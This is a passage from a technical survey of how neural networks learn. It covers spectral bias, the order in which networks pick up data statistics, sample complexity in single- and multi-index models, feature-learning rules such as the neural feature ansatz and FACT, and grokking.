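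In this experiment, the network learned the lowest frequency first only because that frequency had the largest coefficient. The theory predicts that the network would have learned frequency 5 first if its coefficient had been the largest.

### Low frequencies first

When a network has to fit a curve, frequency itself affects what it learns first. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network on 200 points of a function of one variable, a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10 and so on up to 50. The network fitted the low frequencies first. It still did so when the amplitude rose with the frequency, from 0.1 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.

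Fixed-feature training, in which the error splits into the eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel and each part shrinks at a rate set by its eigenvalue, offers one explanation. As *Spectral methods* (2026) summarises, patterns with large eigenvalues train quickly, and for some architectures these are the low frequencies. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives a training time proportional to k² for frequency k in very wide, shallow networks. By this rule, frequency 50 takes a hundred times as long as frequency 5.

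It also explains why amplitude made no difference. If the error in each wave shrinks by a fixed percentage per step, a wave ten times as high reaches 90% of its target at the same time. In modular addition, the weights start near zero and the coefficient drives their growth, so the coefficient's size decides the order. Rahaman and colleagues also use "frequency" to mean how rapidly the correct output changes as the input moves, whereas in modular addition it describes a pattern across the entries of the input list. A fully connected network has no built-in preference among such patterns.

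*On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports that networks also learn low frequencies before high ones under optimisers other than plain gradient descent, including the quasi-Newton method L-BFGS. The architecture must therefore contribute to this order, and it can also produce exceptions. For example, two-layer ReLU networks without constant terms cannot represent certain low, odd frequencies, however long they train.

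Rahaman and colleagues also tested whether the order of learning protects a network from noise. They trained a network to distinguish two classes of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, after adding a wave to the correct answers as noise. With a high-frequency wave, the error on clean validation data fell early, then rose as the network fitted the wave. With a low-frequency wave, the network fitted the noise from the start, and the lowest validation error was higher. So early stopping worked, as it does for the linear modes, only when the noise was of a kind the network learns late.

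Measuring frequency is harder in large image networks, whose inputs have thousands of dimensions. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, developed ways to measure it for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and found the same bias. But changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to raise the overall frequency of the learned function while lowering it near the examples of each class. A good classifier apparently has to be smooth around its examples and change quickly elsewhere.

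### Means, then covariances, then higher-order statistics

We can also describe the order by which statistics of the data a network uses. The simplest is the mean, such as the average picture of an aeroplane. The covariance measures how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. Higher-order statistics describe relations among three or more pixels, which include most of what makes an edge or a wing recognisable.

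Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, first worked this out for a single neuron that separates two classes of points. Its weights initially turn towards the difference between the two class means. They then adjust for the covariance within each class, and finally a correction from fourth-order statistics moves them towards the best solution. The boundary between the classes is a straight line throughout, so the learned function never becomes more complex, although the statistics that determine the line's direction do.

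In one experiment, researchers trained a deep network, ResNet18, separately on CIFAR-10 and on imitations that preserve more and more of its statistics, and always tested it on real images. The crudest imitation consists of random images with the correct mean and covariance for each class, which look like coloured fog. Two others consist of images from generative networks, one set more realistic than the other. With the crudest imitation, test accuracy matched that of training on real images for about 50 steps. It matched for about 1,000 steps with the less realistic generated images and about 2,000 with the more realistic ones.

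The pattern also appeared in a transformer and in a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, so small random initial weights cannot fully explain it.

These comparisons are indirect because they involve networks trained on different data. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, trained image networks only on real data and altered the test images instead. They edited pictures of one class to have the mean and covariance of another, changing each picture as little as possible. After about 1,000 training steps, one network assigned more than 40% of the edited pictures to the new class, which a network that ignored these statistics would almost never do. They also tested the networks on random images that matched a class only in its low-order statistics. Accuracy on these images rose early in training and later fell, often below chance. Networks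 of very different sizes went through nearly the same stages.

Belrose and colleagues extended the idea to text by proving that the frequencies of token sequences are moments, a class of statistics that includes means and covariances. The frequencies of single tokens (words or pieces of words) correspond to the mean, and those of pairs correspond to second-order statistics. The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training, on artificial text. One kind had the correct frequencies of single tokens but was otherwise random, while another had the correct frequencies of adjacent pairs. The models predicted the single-token text best early in training and the pair text best somewhat later. Their predictions on both then got worse as they became more closely fitted to real language. Later still, the larger models improved again, probably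 because they had learned to infer the statistics of an unfamiliar text while processing it.

Bardone, Merger and Goldt found the same order in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026), they trained one on grey-scale CIFAR-10 images. For about the first 1,000 training steps, the model removed noise equally well from real images and from random images with the same mean and covariance. After that, it became better on the real images.

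They also calculated how much data each stage requires, using artificial inputs with d entries and a simplified denoiser. The inputs look like random noise except along two directions. The first has a larger variance than the rest, while the second has ordinary variance but an unusual distribution of values, which shows up only in fourth-order statistics. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the denoiser needs about d examples to find the first direction and at least d³ to find the second. For d = 100, that is a hundred examples compared with a million. But if the values along the two directions are correlated, about d examples are enough for both. Learning the first direction then helps the denoiser find the second, much as learning each simple term of a "staircase" function helps a network find the next.

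All these experiments infer what a network uses from its outputs. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) examines the internal features of a vision model and scores each by how much computation the model needs to extract it. Simple features dominate early in training, and complex ones emerge gradually. As training goes on, the features that matter most for the model's decisions also become available in progressively earlier layers.

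### Does training favour simple patterns or common ones?

Researchers still have no agreed measure of simplicity to explain these results. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) found that image networks begin with an essentially linear classifier, but left open which measure of complexity grows during training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, point out that the order in which networks learn frequencies and the order in which they learn statistics are separate findings, since the first concerns the learned function and the second concerns the data. They suggest that both may arise simply because networks learn common patterns first, and common patterns in nature, or in the data people collect, happen to be simple.

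Much of the evidence fits this view as well as it fits a preference for simplicity. A pair of words can never be more common than either word alone, so a learner that learned patterns strictly in order of how common they are would also learn single words first. In the linear network, all the modes are equally simple, since each links one input pattern to one answer pattern. Their strengths are sums over the training examples, so a pattern that many examples share tends to be learned first. In modular addition, the order of learning likewise follows the size of the coefficients.

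Telling the explanations apart requires patterns that are equally common but differ in complexity. A few such cases exist, and they suggest that networks learn simpler patterns first even when those patterns are no more common. In Rahaman and colleagues' function, every training point contained all ten waves, and the network learned the slow ones first even when they were the weakest. In Bardone and colleagues' artificial data, every input varies along both special directions, but the network needs far more examples to find one than the other.

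The clearest case is an experiment by Shah and colleagues, discussed in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), in which each input has a simple feature and a complex one. A single threshold on the simple feature separates the classes, while on the complex feature one class lies in a band between two regions of the other. Networks relied on the simple feature even when it predicted the label less well. Later work attributed this at least partly to the simple solution occupying about a million times as much volume in weight space as the complex one.

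*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* reports something similar for images whose texture determines their class. Networks relied on a few coarse, slowly varying components of the image, although the many fine-grained components predicted the class better. This is weaker evidence against Biderman and colleagues' suggestion, because coarse components are also more prominent in natural images.

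A preference for simple features could also be a side effect of learning them first. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) tested this by training a network until it had mastered the hard feature before adding the easy one. The hard feature became somewhat more prominent in the network's internal representation, but the easy one still dominated. The easy feature was also already available before any training, since a linear readout could recover it from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

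Both influences may well be at work. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) proposes an account of how they trade off, based on data compression. A feature takes some number of bits to describe, but saves bits on every label it helps to predict. Suppose a simple feature takes 10 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty per label, while a complex one takes 100 bits and leaves 0.1. The totals for n examples are 10 + 0.5n and 100 + 0.1n bits, so the complex feature gives the smaller total above 225 examples. If it improves on the simple one in only half of the examples, the threshold doubles to 450. On a partly artificial benchmark, networks switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor as the amount of data grew.

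That theory concerns the amount of data rather than the time spent training, but it suggests how to test Biderman and colleagues' idea. Researchers could independently vary how complex features are and how many training examples contain them, then record which the network learns first. If only frequency matters, the network should learn a complex feature before a simple one whenever the complex feature appears in more examples. If simplicity matters too, the complex feature should have to be more frequent by a margin that grows with its complexity.

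## How does gradient descent find the few input directions that matter?

Bardone and colleagues' denoiser needed about d examples to find one direction in its input and at least d³ to find another. Theorists have worked out how many examples are needed in most detail for a simpler problem, where the correct answer depends on only one or a few directions of a high-dimensional input.

### Index models

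A single-index target has the form y = g(u·x), where u is a direction of length 1 and the link function g turns the number u·x into the answer y. The d entries of the input x are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A multi-index target, y = g(u₁·x, …, u_r·x), depends on r directions, with r much smaller than d. The input distribution is the same in every direction, so the network cannot find u from the inputs alone and has to use the answers.

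Fixed features handle this problem poorly. A general cubic polynomial in 100 variables has 176,851 coefficients. If the target is a cubic function of u·x, the 100 entries of u and the four coefficients of g determine it, but a kernel that treats all directions alike cannot use this simpler structure. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) report in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* that such kernels, including the NTK, need on the order of d^q examples to learn a polynomial of degree q. For a cubic with d = 100, that is about a million examples, ignoring constants. In principle, about d examples contain enough information to determine u.

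### The information exponent

In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) calculated how many examples stochastic gradient descent (SGD) needs to find the hidden direction u if it uses each example only once. They tracked the overlap m = w·u, where w is a neuron's weights rescaled to length 1. The squares of a random w's overlaps with d perpendicular directions add up to 1, so m typically starts near 1/√d, or 0.1 for d = 100.

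How fast m grows depends on the link function. We can write g as a sum of Hermite polynomials, the first of which are

He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z and He₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

When z has a standard normal distribution, these polynomials are uncorrelated. The information exponent k* is the lowest degree above zero that appears in the sum. For example, z³ equals He₃(z) + 3He₁(z), so its exponent is 1, while z³ − 3z is He₃(z) alone and has exponent 3. Because z³ rises with z, the correlation between y and the input points towards u. In z³ − 3z, the term −3z cancels that correlation exactly.

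If a neuron computes He_k(w·x) and the target contains He_k(u·x), the average of their product is k!m^k. Products of different degrees average to zero. Gradient descent changes w to increase this average, so m grows at a rate proportional to its derivative, which is proportional to m^(k−1). While m is small, the lowest degree dominates, and

dm/dt ≈ c·m^(k*−1).

If c = 1 and d = 10,000, m starts at 0.01. Reaching m = 0.5 takes 0.49 units of time if k* = 1, 3.9 units if k* = 2, and 98 units if k* = 3. When k* = 3, going from 0.5 to nearly 1 takes about one more unit.

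Noise increases the number of examples needed because it limits the learning rate η. A single example pushes w in a mostly random direction, and rescaling w to length 1 afterwards shrinks the overlap m by about η²dm. The useful part of the push increases the overlap by about η·m^(k*−1). At the start, this increase is larger than the shrinkage only if η is below about d^(−k*/2). For k* of 3 or more, the overlap needs about d^((k*−2)/2) units of time to grow. Dividing this by the largest allowed η gives about d^(k*−1) steps, each of which uses a new example.

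Ben Arous and colleagues proved that this estimate is right up to logarithmic factors. One-pass SGD needs about d examples for k* = 1, d log d for k* = 2 and d^(k*−1) for larger exponents. They also showed that when k* is at least 2, the initial search for a noticeable overlap uses almost all the data. Their lower bound for larger exponents assumes a small learning rate, but *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) finds that ordinary one-pass SGD needs about d^(k*−1) steps even without that assumption.

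For the target z³ − 3z with d = 100, one-pass SGD therefore needs roughly 10⁴ examples, compared with 10⁶ for a kernel method. The network needs fewer because SGD can turn its neurons towards u, although nearly all of the examples are used to find that direction.

### Staircases and leaps

With several relevant directions, finding one can make the next easier to find. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, studied inputs whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and compared two targets:

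x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₃.

Both targets depend on the same three input entries, and any method with fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either. A two-layer mean-field network trained with one-pass SGD learns the first from about d examples, but that many are not enough for the second.

In the first target, x₁ correlates with the answer on its own, so neurons soon put weight on it. The network can then learn x₂, because among inputs with x₁ = 1 the answer is 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, which correlates with x₂. After that it can learn x₃, because the answer is 2 + x₃ when x₂ is also 1. In the second target, no single entry or pair of entries predicts anything about the answer, so the network has to find all three at once. The initial gradient along the relevant entries is of order 1/d, or 0.01 for d = 100, compared with order 1 along x₁ in the first target.

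Abbe and colleagues proved that a network of this kind can learn a target from about d examples only if the target's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new entry. This condition is also sufficient, apart from exceptional choices of the coefficients. The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ meets the condition, but x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ doesn't, because x₃x₄ adds two new entries.

*SGD learning on neural networks* (2023), by the same researchers, extends the idea by defining the leap L of a target as the largest number of new entries that any term adds, using the most favourable order. The target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ has a leap of 4, since its last term adds x₄, x₅, x₆ and x₇. For Gaussian inputs, each new entry counts as many times as its Hermite degree, so He₃(x₁) has a leap of 3, which is also its information exponent. The researchers conjectured that one-pass SGD needs about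 d^(L−1) steps for leaps of 2 or more, and proved a version of this for certain Gaussian targets and two-layer networks trained one layer at a time.

Adding a simpler term to a target can therefore greatly reduce the number of steps needed to learn it. A product of six entries has a leap of 6 and needs about d⁵ steps, or 10¹⁰ for d = 100. If the target also contains the product of the first three of those entries, the leap drops to 3 and the number of steps to about d², or 10⁴.

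In one experiment with d = 100, Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 neurons on the sum of four products, which multiplied the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 entries of the input. The test error fell in drops with long plateaus between them, as in Kunin and colleagues' theory. On this account, the length of each plateau depends on the leap, the number of entries the network still has to find together. But the proof of this sequence requires the leaps to grow as training goes on.

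### What changes when training reuses examples

One-pass SGD uses each training example only once, but developers often go through their data many times. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) note in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* that recent research on language models also compares single and repeated passes, as developers run short of new text. Abbe and colleagues had conjectured that reusing examples could lower the number needed to about d^(L/2), but no further.

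Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) disproved this in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*. They trained a neuron on the target He₃(u·x) with d = 5,000 and batches of 15,000 examples. After two steps on the same batch, the neuron had a clear overlap with u. When it got a new batch at every step, it learned nothing, even though it saw more data.

Lee and colleagues explain the effect with a short calculation. Start a neuron at w = 0 and train it on one example, considering only the part of the gradient that involves the answer. The first step sets w to ησ′(0)yx. When the same example comes back, w·x equals ησ′(0)‖x‖²y, so the neuron's input already contains the answer. The second step then adds

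ηy·σ′(ησ′(0)‖x‖²y)·x.

The first step multiplied x by the answer y, and the second multiplies x by a nonlinear function of y, which may include terms such as y³. For y = z³ − 3z, with z = u·x, the average of yz is 0 but the average of y³z is 324, so a y³ term lets the second step detect the direction u, which the first step missed.

The learning rate must be large enough that η‖x‖² is of order 1. If it is much smaller, the function of y in the second step is almost linear and reveals little about which directions matter. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) studies how SGD moves between these two behaviours as the learning rate changes.

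This mechanism fails for symmetric targets. If g is even, as He₄ is, then any function of y has the same value for z and −z, so its average product with z is zero. Dandi and colleagues proved that gradient descent cannot find u for such targets in a fixed number of steps on a batch of order d. In their simulations, neither new nor reused batches helped with He₄.

The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the answers can produce. It is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all others, as *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarises. Lee and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can learn any single-index polynomial from about d examples if training reuses batches, although their proof requires a variant of SGD that trains one layer at a time.

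The following counts are for d = 100 and leave out constants and logarithms, which could multiply the smaller numbers several times over.

| Link function | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Fixed-feature kernel | One-pass SGD | SGD with reused batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ | 1 | 1 | 10⁶ | 10² | 10² |
| z² | 2 | 2 | 10⁴ | 10² | 10² |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | 10⁶ | 10⁴ | 10² |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | 10⁸ | 10⁶ | 10² |

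Lee and colleagues also trained an ordinary ReLU network with 1,024 neurons on He₃. When they took repeated steps on one batch, test error was low once the batch had roughly d examples. When they used new examples at every step, the neurons had no noticeable overlap with the relevant direction even after more than about d² examples. So the information exponent describes how many examples gradient descent needs when it sees each one once, and is a poor guide to what it can learn from a fixed training set.

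### The best current bounds

For even targets, transforming the answers cannot lower the exponent below 2, and one-pass SGD needs about d log d examples. Kovačević and colleagues proved that using the full training set at every step does not remove the logarithm for g(z) = z² with a loss that depends only on the correlation between output and answer, because a few examples with extreme answers dominate the gradient and pull the neuron in irrelevant directions. If both the target and the neuron use a version of z² that levels off for large inputs, about d examples are enough, while one-pass SGD still needs d log d. They also proved that, in this setting, gradient descent with the squared loss and small initial weights recovers u exactly, in a number of steps that grows only as log d. The reduction in examples is small, but it comes from reuse itself, since no transformation of the answers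 could produce it.

*The Generative Leap* (2025) extends the generative exponent to targets that depend on several directions, and determines how many examples efficient algorithms need to learn them. For almost all common targets, about d examples are enough. However, a specialised algorithm achieves this, and a network trained by gradient descent might need more.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues largely closed this gap in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025). They proved that a two-layer network can learn a broad class of multi-index polynomials from about d examples in about d² computing time. Both figures are optimal up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of d. Early in training, each step approximately multiplies a neuron's weights by a matrix built from the inputs and transformed answers. This matrix has large eigenvalues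 for relevant directions and small ones for random directions.

The first layer has to train for enough such steps to suppress the noise, but stop before it loses the weaker features. Suppose two relevant directions have eigenvalues of 1 and 0.5, and the noise has eigenvalues of up to 0.2. After six multiplications, the second direction has 1.6% of the first one's strength and each noise direction has at most 0.006%, so a later layer can still use both relevant directions. After 30 multiplications, the second direction has shrunk to a billionth of the first, and all the neurons point the same way.

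The proof covers only training one layer at a time, and it excludes targets in which some directions remain hidden until the network has learned others, even after the answers are transformed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point to a 2026 result by Montanari and Wang that covers standard gradient descent. That result gives the exact number of examples per input dimension at which learning starts, but it guarantees only a partial overlap with some of the directions. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) notes that rigorous results for general multi-index targets are still scarce, because the difficulty depends on how the link function combines the directions.

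### What the first layer contains after training

In an index model, we know which directions the network should find. For real data we don't, so researchers have looked for a rule that relates a trained layer's weights to the function the network computes. In 2024, Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed the neural feature ansatz,

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ E[∇f ∇fᵀ].

Each row of W₁ contains the input weights of one first-layer neuron. The j-th diagonal entry of W₁ᵀW₁ is the sum of the squared weights on input j, so it measures how strongly the layer responds to that input. On the right-hand side, ∇f is the gradient with respect to the input, and the j-th diagonal entry is the average squared sensitivity of the output to input j. According to the ansatz, a layer responds most to the inputs, and combinations of inputs, that most affect the output. For a network that has learned a single-index target, ∇f equals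 g′(u·x)u, so the right-hand side contains only the direction u.

In general, the right-hand side needs an exponent that depends on the architecture. For example, the two-layer linear network f(x) = awx with a = w = 2 has a squared gradient of 16 and a squared first-layer weight of 4, so the rule holds with an exponent of 1/2. For a linear network with L layers of equal strength, the exponent is 1/L.

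*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier experiments confirmed the ansatz in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers. Simon and colleagues count it among the simple empirical laws of deep learning.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also used the ansatz to build a learning method called the recursive feature machine. It fits the training data with a kernel, calculates the average on the right-hand side of the ansatz for the fitted function, and uses the result to stretch the inputs along the directions that affected the output most. It then repeats these steps. On 120 tabular datasets, Boix-Adsera and colleagues measured an average test accuracy of 85.10% for this method and 83.71% for the same kind of kernel without learned features.

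They also tested it on products of a few hidden entries among 50, a kind of target with a large leap. With 50,000 examples, it identified which four entries were relevant, from 230,300 possible combinations. A kernel can therefore find the relevant directions without gradient descent on a network's weights, if its inputs are repeatedly adapted to the function it has fitted so far.

Because the ansatz came from observation, it did not explain why the relation should hold or when it might fail. Boix-Adsera and colleagues derived an alternative, the Features at Convergence Theorem (FACT), which they presented at the ICLR conference as *FACT* (2026). It assumes weight decay, a penalty of (λ/2)‖W‖² on large weights. When training has converged, the gradient of the total loss is zero, which for the first layer means

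λW₁ + (1/n) Σ_i δ_i x_iᵀ = 0,

where δ_i is the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to the neurons' inputs W₁x_i. Multiplying by W₁ᵀ from the left turns δ_i into the gradient with respect to x_i, and rearranging gives

W₁ᵀW₁ = −(1/(nλ)) Σ_i (∇_x ℓ_i) x_iᵀ.

The layer's weights thus depend on how the remaining error on each example would change with the input. Suppose we train f(x) = awx on the single example x = 1, y = 1, with the loss ½(y − f)² and λ = 0.1 for both weights. Training from equal positive weights ends at a² = w² = 0.9, with an output of 0.9 and a remaining error of 0.1. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is −0.1 × 0.9 = −0.09, and dividing by −λ gives 0.9, the correct value of w². The ansatz also gives 0.9, the square root of the squared gradient of f (0.81).

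The two rules usually agree. Boix-Adsera and colleagues showed that, for a common class of kernels, both rules sum the same terms over pairs of examples but use different measures of the pair's similarity to weight them. On addition modulo 61, the two measures were almost exactly proportional.

The target y = 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ was constructed to make FACT and the ansatz disagree. Nearly all the inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0), and about one in 100,000 is a random combination of zeros, ones and twos. At the common input, the output responds slightly to x₁ and x₂ and not at all to x₃ and x₄, so the ansatz predicts that the first layer will concentrate on x₁ and x₂. But to fit the rare inputs, the network must also compute x₃x₄, which needs larger weights because its coefficient is 50 times as large. In a trained network with ten neurons, the cosine similarity between W₁ᵀW₁ and the prediction was 0.994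 for FACT and less than 0.068 for the ansatz.

The trained network followed FACT, as any network with weight decay must once its gradient is zero. In five-layer ReLU networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, FACT also generally matched the final weights better than the ansatz did. But its match to the weights was poor for most of training and improved sharply only near the end. Because FACT holds at every stationary point, including those with poor features, it cannot predict which features gradient descent will learn. The ansatz is less reliable in principle, but it relates the weights to the learned function without using the remaining training errors.

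### How far do the results for Gaussian inputs carry over?

The exponents depend heavily on the input distribution. The target y = z³ − 3z is hard for one-pass SGD only because the average of z⁴ is exactly 3 for a standard normal variable, which makes the average of yz zero. If u picks out a single input entry that is uniformly distributed with variance 1, the average of z⁴ is 1.8. The average of yz is then 1.8 − 3 = −1.2, so the answer correlates directly with that entry.

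Real inputs also vary more in some directions than in others, and the high-variance directions may be relevant to the task. In Bardone and colleagues' model, gradient descent needed much less data to find the harder direction when that direction was correlated with a high-variance one. The Gaussian results can therefore greatly overstate how much data a real task requires. *From Information to Generative Exponent* mentions an extension to other input distributions, but only those that look the same in every direction.

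Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, take a less exact approach that covers more architectures. They start from the probability that a network with random weights matches the target well. If this probability is e^(−E), training in their Bayesian model needs a number of examples proportional to E, because each example can raise the relative probability of good networks by only a limited factor on average. They estimate E by comparing several ways the neurons could represent the target and choosing the most probable.

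For a three-layer network with N₁ and N₂ neurons in its hidden layers and the target He₃(u·x), they obtained three estimates, again ignoring constants:

- With fixed features in both layers, the network needs d³ examples.
- If some second-layer neurons specialise in u·x, it needs √(N₂d).
- If some first-layer neurons specialise in u·x and the whole second layer shifts slightly towards the target, it needs (N₁N₂d)^(1/3).

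With d = 100 and N₂ = 1,000, the first estimate is a million and the second is 316. Increasing N₁ from 100 to 1,000 raises the third from 215 to 464, above the second estimate, so widening the first layer should move the specialised neurons from the first layer to the second. Rubin and colleagues observed this shift in their experiments. When all the widths grew in proportion to d, the number of examples needed also grew in proportion to d, as predicted.

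They applied the same reasoning to an attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a text. For a cubic target, the predicted number of examples grows with the square root of the context length, so a context four times as long needs only twice as many examples. The experimental results matched this prediction.

Rubin and colleagues use the Gaussian distribution only as a neutral baseline for measuring how well a function matches the target, so their bound doesn't require Gaussian training inputs. But the estimates rely on heuristic rules, and the model describes networks after long, noisy training rather than how they change during it. The approach also doesn't yet cover full transformers or many interacting features.

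Two studies from 2026 support Kunin and colleagues' suggestion that a smooth error curve can be the sum of many small steps. The error of large practical networks usually falls as a power of the amount of data, and *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (2026) derives such a curve from many sudden drops. Suppose the j-th feature accounts for a share of the error proportional to 1/j², and the network finds it after 1,000j examples. Once the network has found J features, the remaining error is roughly proportional to 1/J, and therefore to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) derives both plateaus and power laws from one mechanism in a two-layer network. Both results weaken the objection that real loss curves look too smooth to fit the theory, but the first, at least, still assumes Gaussian inputs and training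 one layer at a time.

Index models also lack the redundancy of multi-view data, because only the direction u carries information about the answer in a single-index target. This may be why Allen-Zhu and Li found that averaging several networks did not help on Gaussian inputs.

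## Why can test accuracy rise long after the training data are fitted?

When a network is trained on each example only once, its training error and its error on new data fall together. A network trained repeatedly on the same examples can fit them all early and still fail on new ones. Sometimes its test accuracy rises sharply much later, which researchers call grokking. A theory of grokking has to explain why the network keeps changing after it fits every training example, and why those changes improve its test accuracy.

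### The first report

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer to complete tables of operations such as division modulo 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network trained on half of the 9,312 possible equations. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half hardly rose above chance for the first 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to approach 100%. The test loss rose in the meantime, so stopping training at that sign of over-fitting would have missed the improvement.

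The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. When the training set held 25–30% of the equations in a table of permutations of five objects, each one-percentage-point reduction in that share raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, cutting the share from 30% to 25% makes the median time five to eight times as long. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

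### Fixed features first, learned features later

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) and *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) independently propose similar explanations. The network starts in or near the fixed-feature regime and fits the training data by combining its initial features. If these don't suit the task, the fitted network fails on new inputs. Later the features change, and the network reaches a solution that generalises.

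Lyu and colleagues trained a matrix factorisation model to fill in a 97-by-97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. The model's initial kernel treats almost all the entries as unrelated, so the fixed-feature solution reproduces the known entries and puts zeros everywhere else. A solution with learned features can use the fact that every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers. The model fitted the known entries in about ten steps, but its error on the others dropped only after about a million.

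Kumar and colleagues produced the same delay in a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent without weight decay, the penalty on large weights. The target was the single-index function y = ½(β·x)², where the input x has D entries. Each neuron applied h + (ε/2)h² to its input h. When ε is small, the initial kernel is strongly biased towards linear functions, which are useless for predicting this target. Learning the target with this kernel takes about D² examples, so a network trained on fewer than that, but more than about D, can generalise only by changing its features. The network first fitted a linear function, which lowered the training loss and raised the test loss. After one or two thousand passes through the data, its neurons began to align with β and the test loss fell.

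They could control the delay in several ways:

- **Output scale.** A larger output multiplier, which keeps the features nearly fixed for longer, lengthened the delay. A small enough one removed it.
- **Initial features.** A smaller ε also lengthened the delay, but it led to a lower final test loss, because the network had to learn better features to fit the data.
- **Dataset size.** With 50 examples the network never generalised, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 the training and test losses fell together.

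*Position* (2025), which argues for studying simplified linear models first, attributes grokking to a poor starting point in the fixed-feature regime. To remedy this, it proposes scaling up the targets, or scaling down the inputs, the initial weights or the output.

### How weight decay can cause late feature learning

Lyu and colleagues' theory explains why the rise in test accuracy can be both late and sudden. It covers networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. The weights start at a large scale α, arranged so that the initial output is zero. While the weights are large, tiny changes in their direction are enough to fit the data, so the features barely move. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks the weights roughly as αe^(−λt), so their scale reaches 1 around time (ln α)/λ. Tiny changes in direction are then no longer enough, and the network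 has to change its features to keep fitting the data.

We can follow this in a diagonal linear network, f(x) = Σ (u_k² − v_k²)x_k, with every weight starting at 10 and weight decay λ = 0.001. The gradients of the training loss leave each product u_kv_k unchanged, so weight decay alone shrinks it, as 100e^(−2λt). Suppose fitting the data keeps the coefficient u_k² − v_k² at 1 for a relevant input entry and at 0 for an irrelevant one. The tangent kernel weights each entry by 4(u_k² + v_k²).

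| Time | Kernel weight, relevant entry | Kernel weight, irrelevant entry | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after fitting | 800 | 800 | 1.0 |
| 2,303 = (ln 10)/λ | 8.9 | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| 3,454 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| 4,605 | 4.0 | 0.08 | 50 |

For the first 2,300 units of time, the kernel hardly distinguishes the entries, although the weights shrink tenfold. It then heavily favours the relevant one. Lyu and colleagues trained such a network on 256 examples in which three of 100,000 entries determined the label. Test accuracy was poor at first and later jumped to 100%. By their bounds, which omit constants, the early solution needs about 300,000 examples to generalise and the late one about 100.

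They proved that the switch is sharp when α is large. Slightly before time (ln α)/λ, the network still computes the fixed-feature solution. Slightly after, it has reached a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for fitting the data with the smallest possible weights, though these conditions don't guarantee that the weights are the smallest.

According to the formula, doubling the weight decay halves the delay, whereas the initial scale matters only through its logarithm. Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97. It fitted its training data within a million steps and generalised at around ten million. With their learning rate and weight decay, the weights shrink by a factor of 2.7 every five million steps, so the timing is roughly as expected. Larger initial weights delayed the jump and stronger weight decay brought it forward, although too much weight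 decay stopped the network from fitting the training data.

The late solution can generalise worse than the early one. Lyu and colleagues also constructed data that suited the early solution. On these data, the network first reached 100% test accuracy, then fell to nearly 50% after much more training, which they call "misgrokking".

### Does the size of the weights matter in itself?

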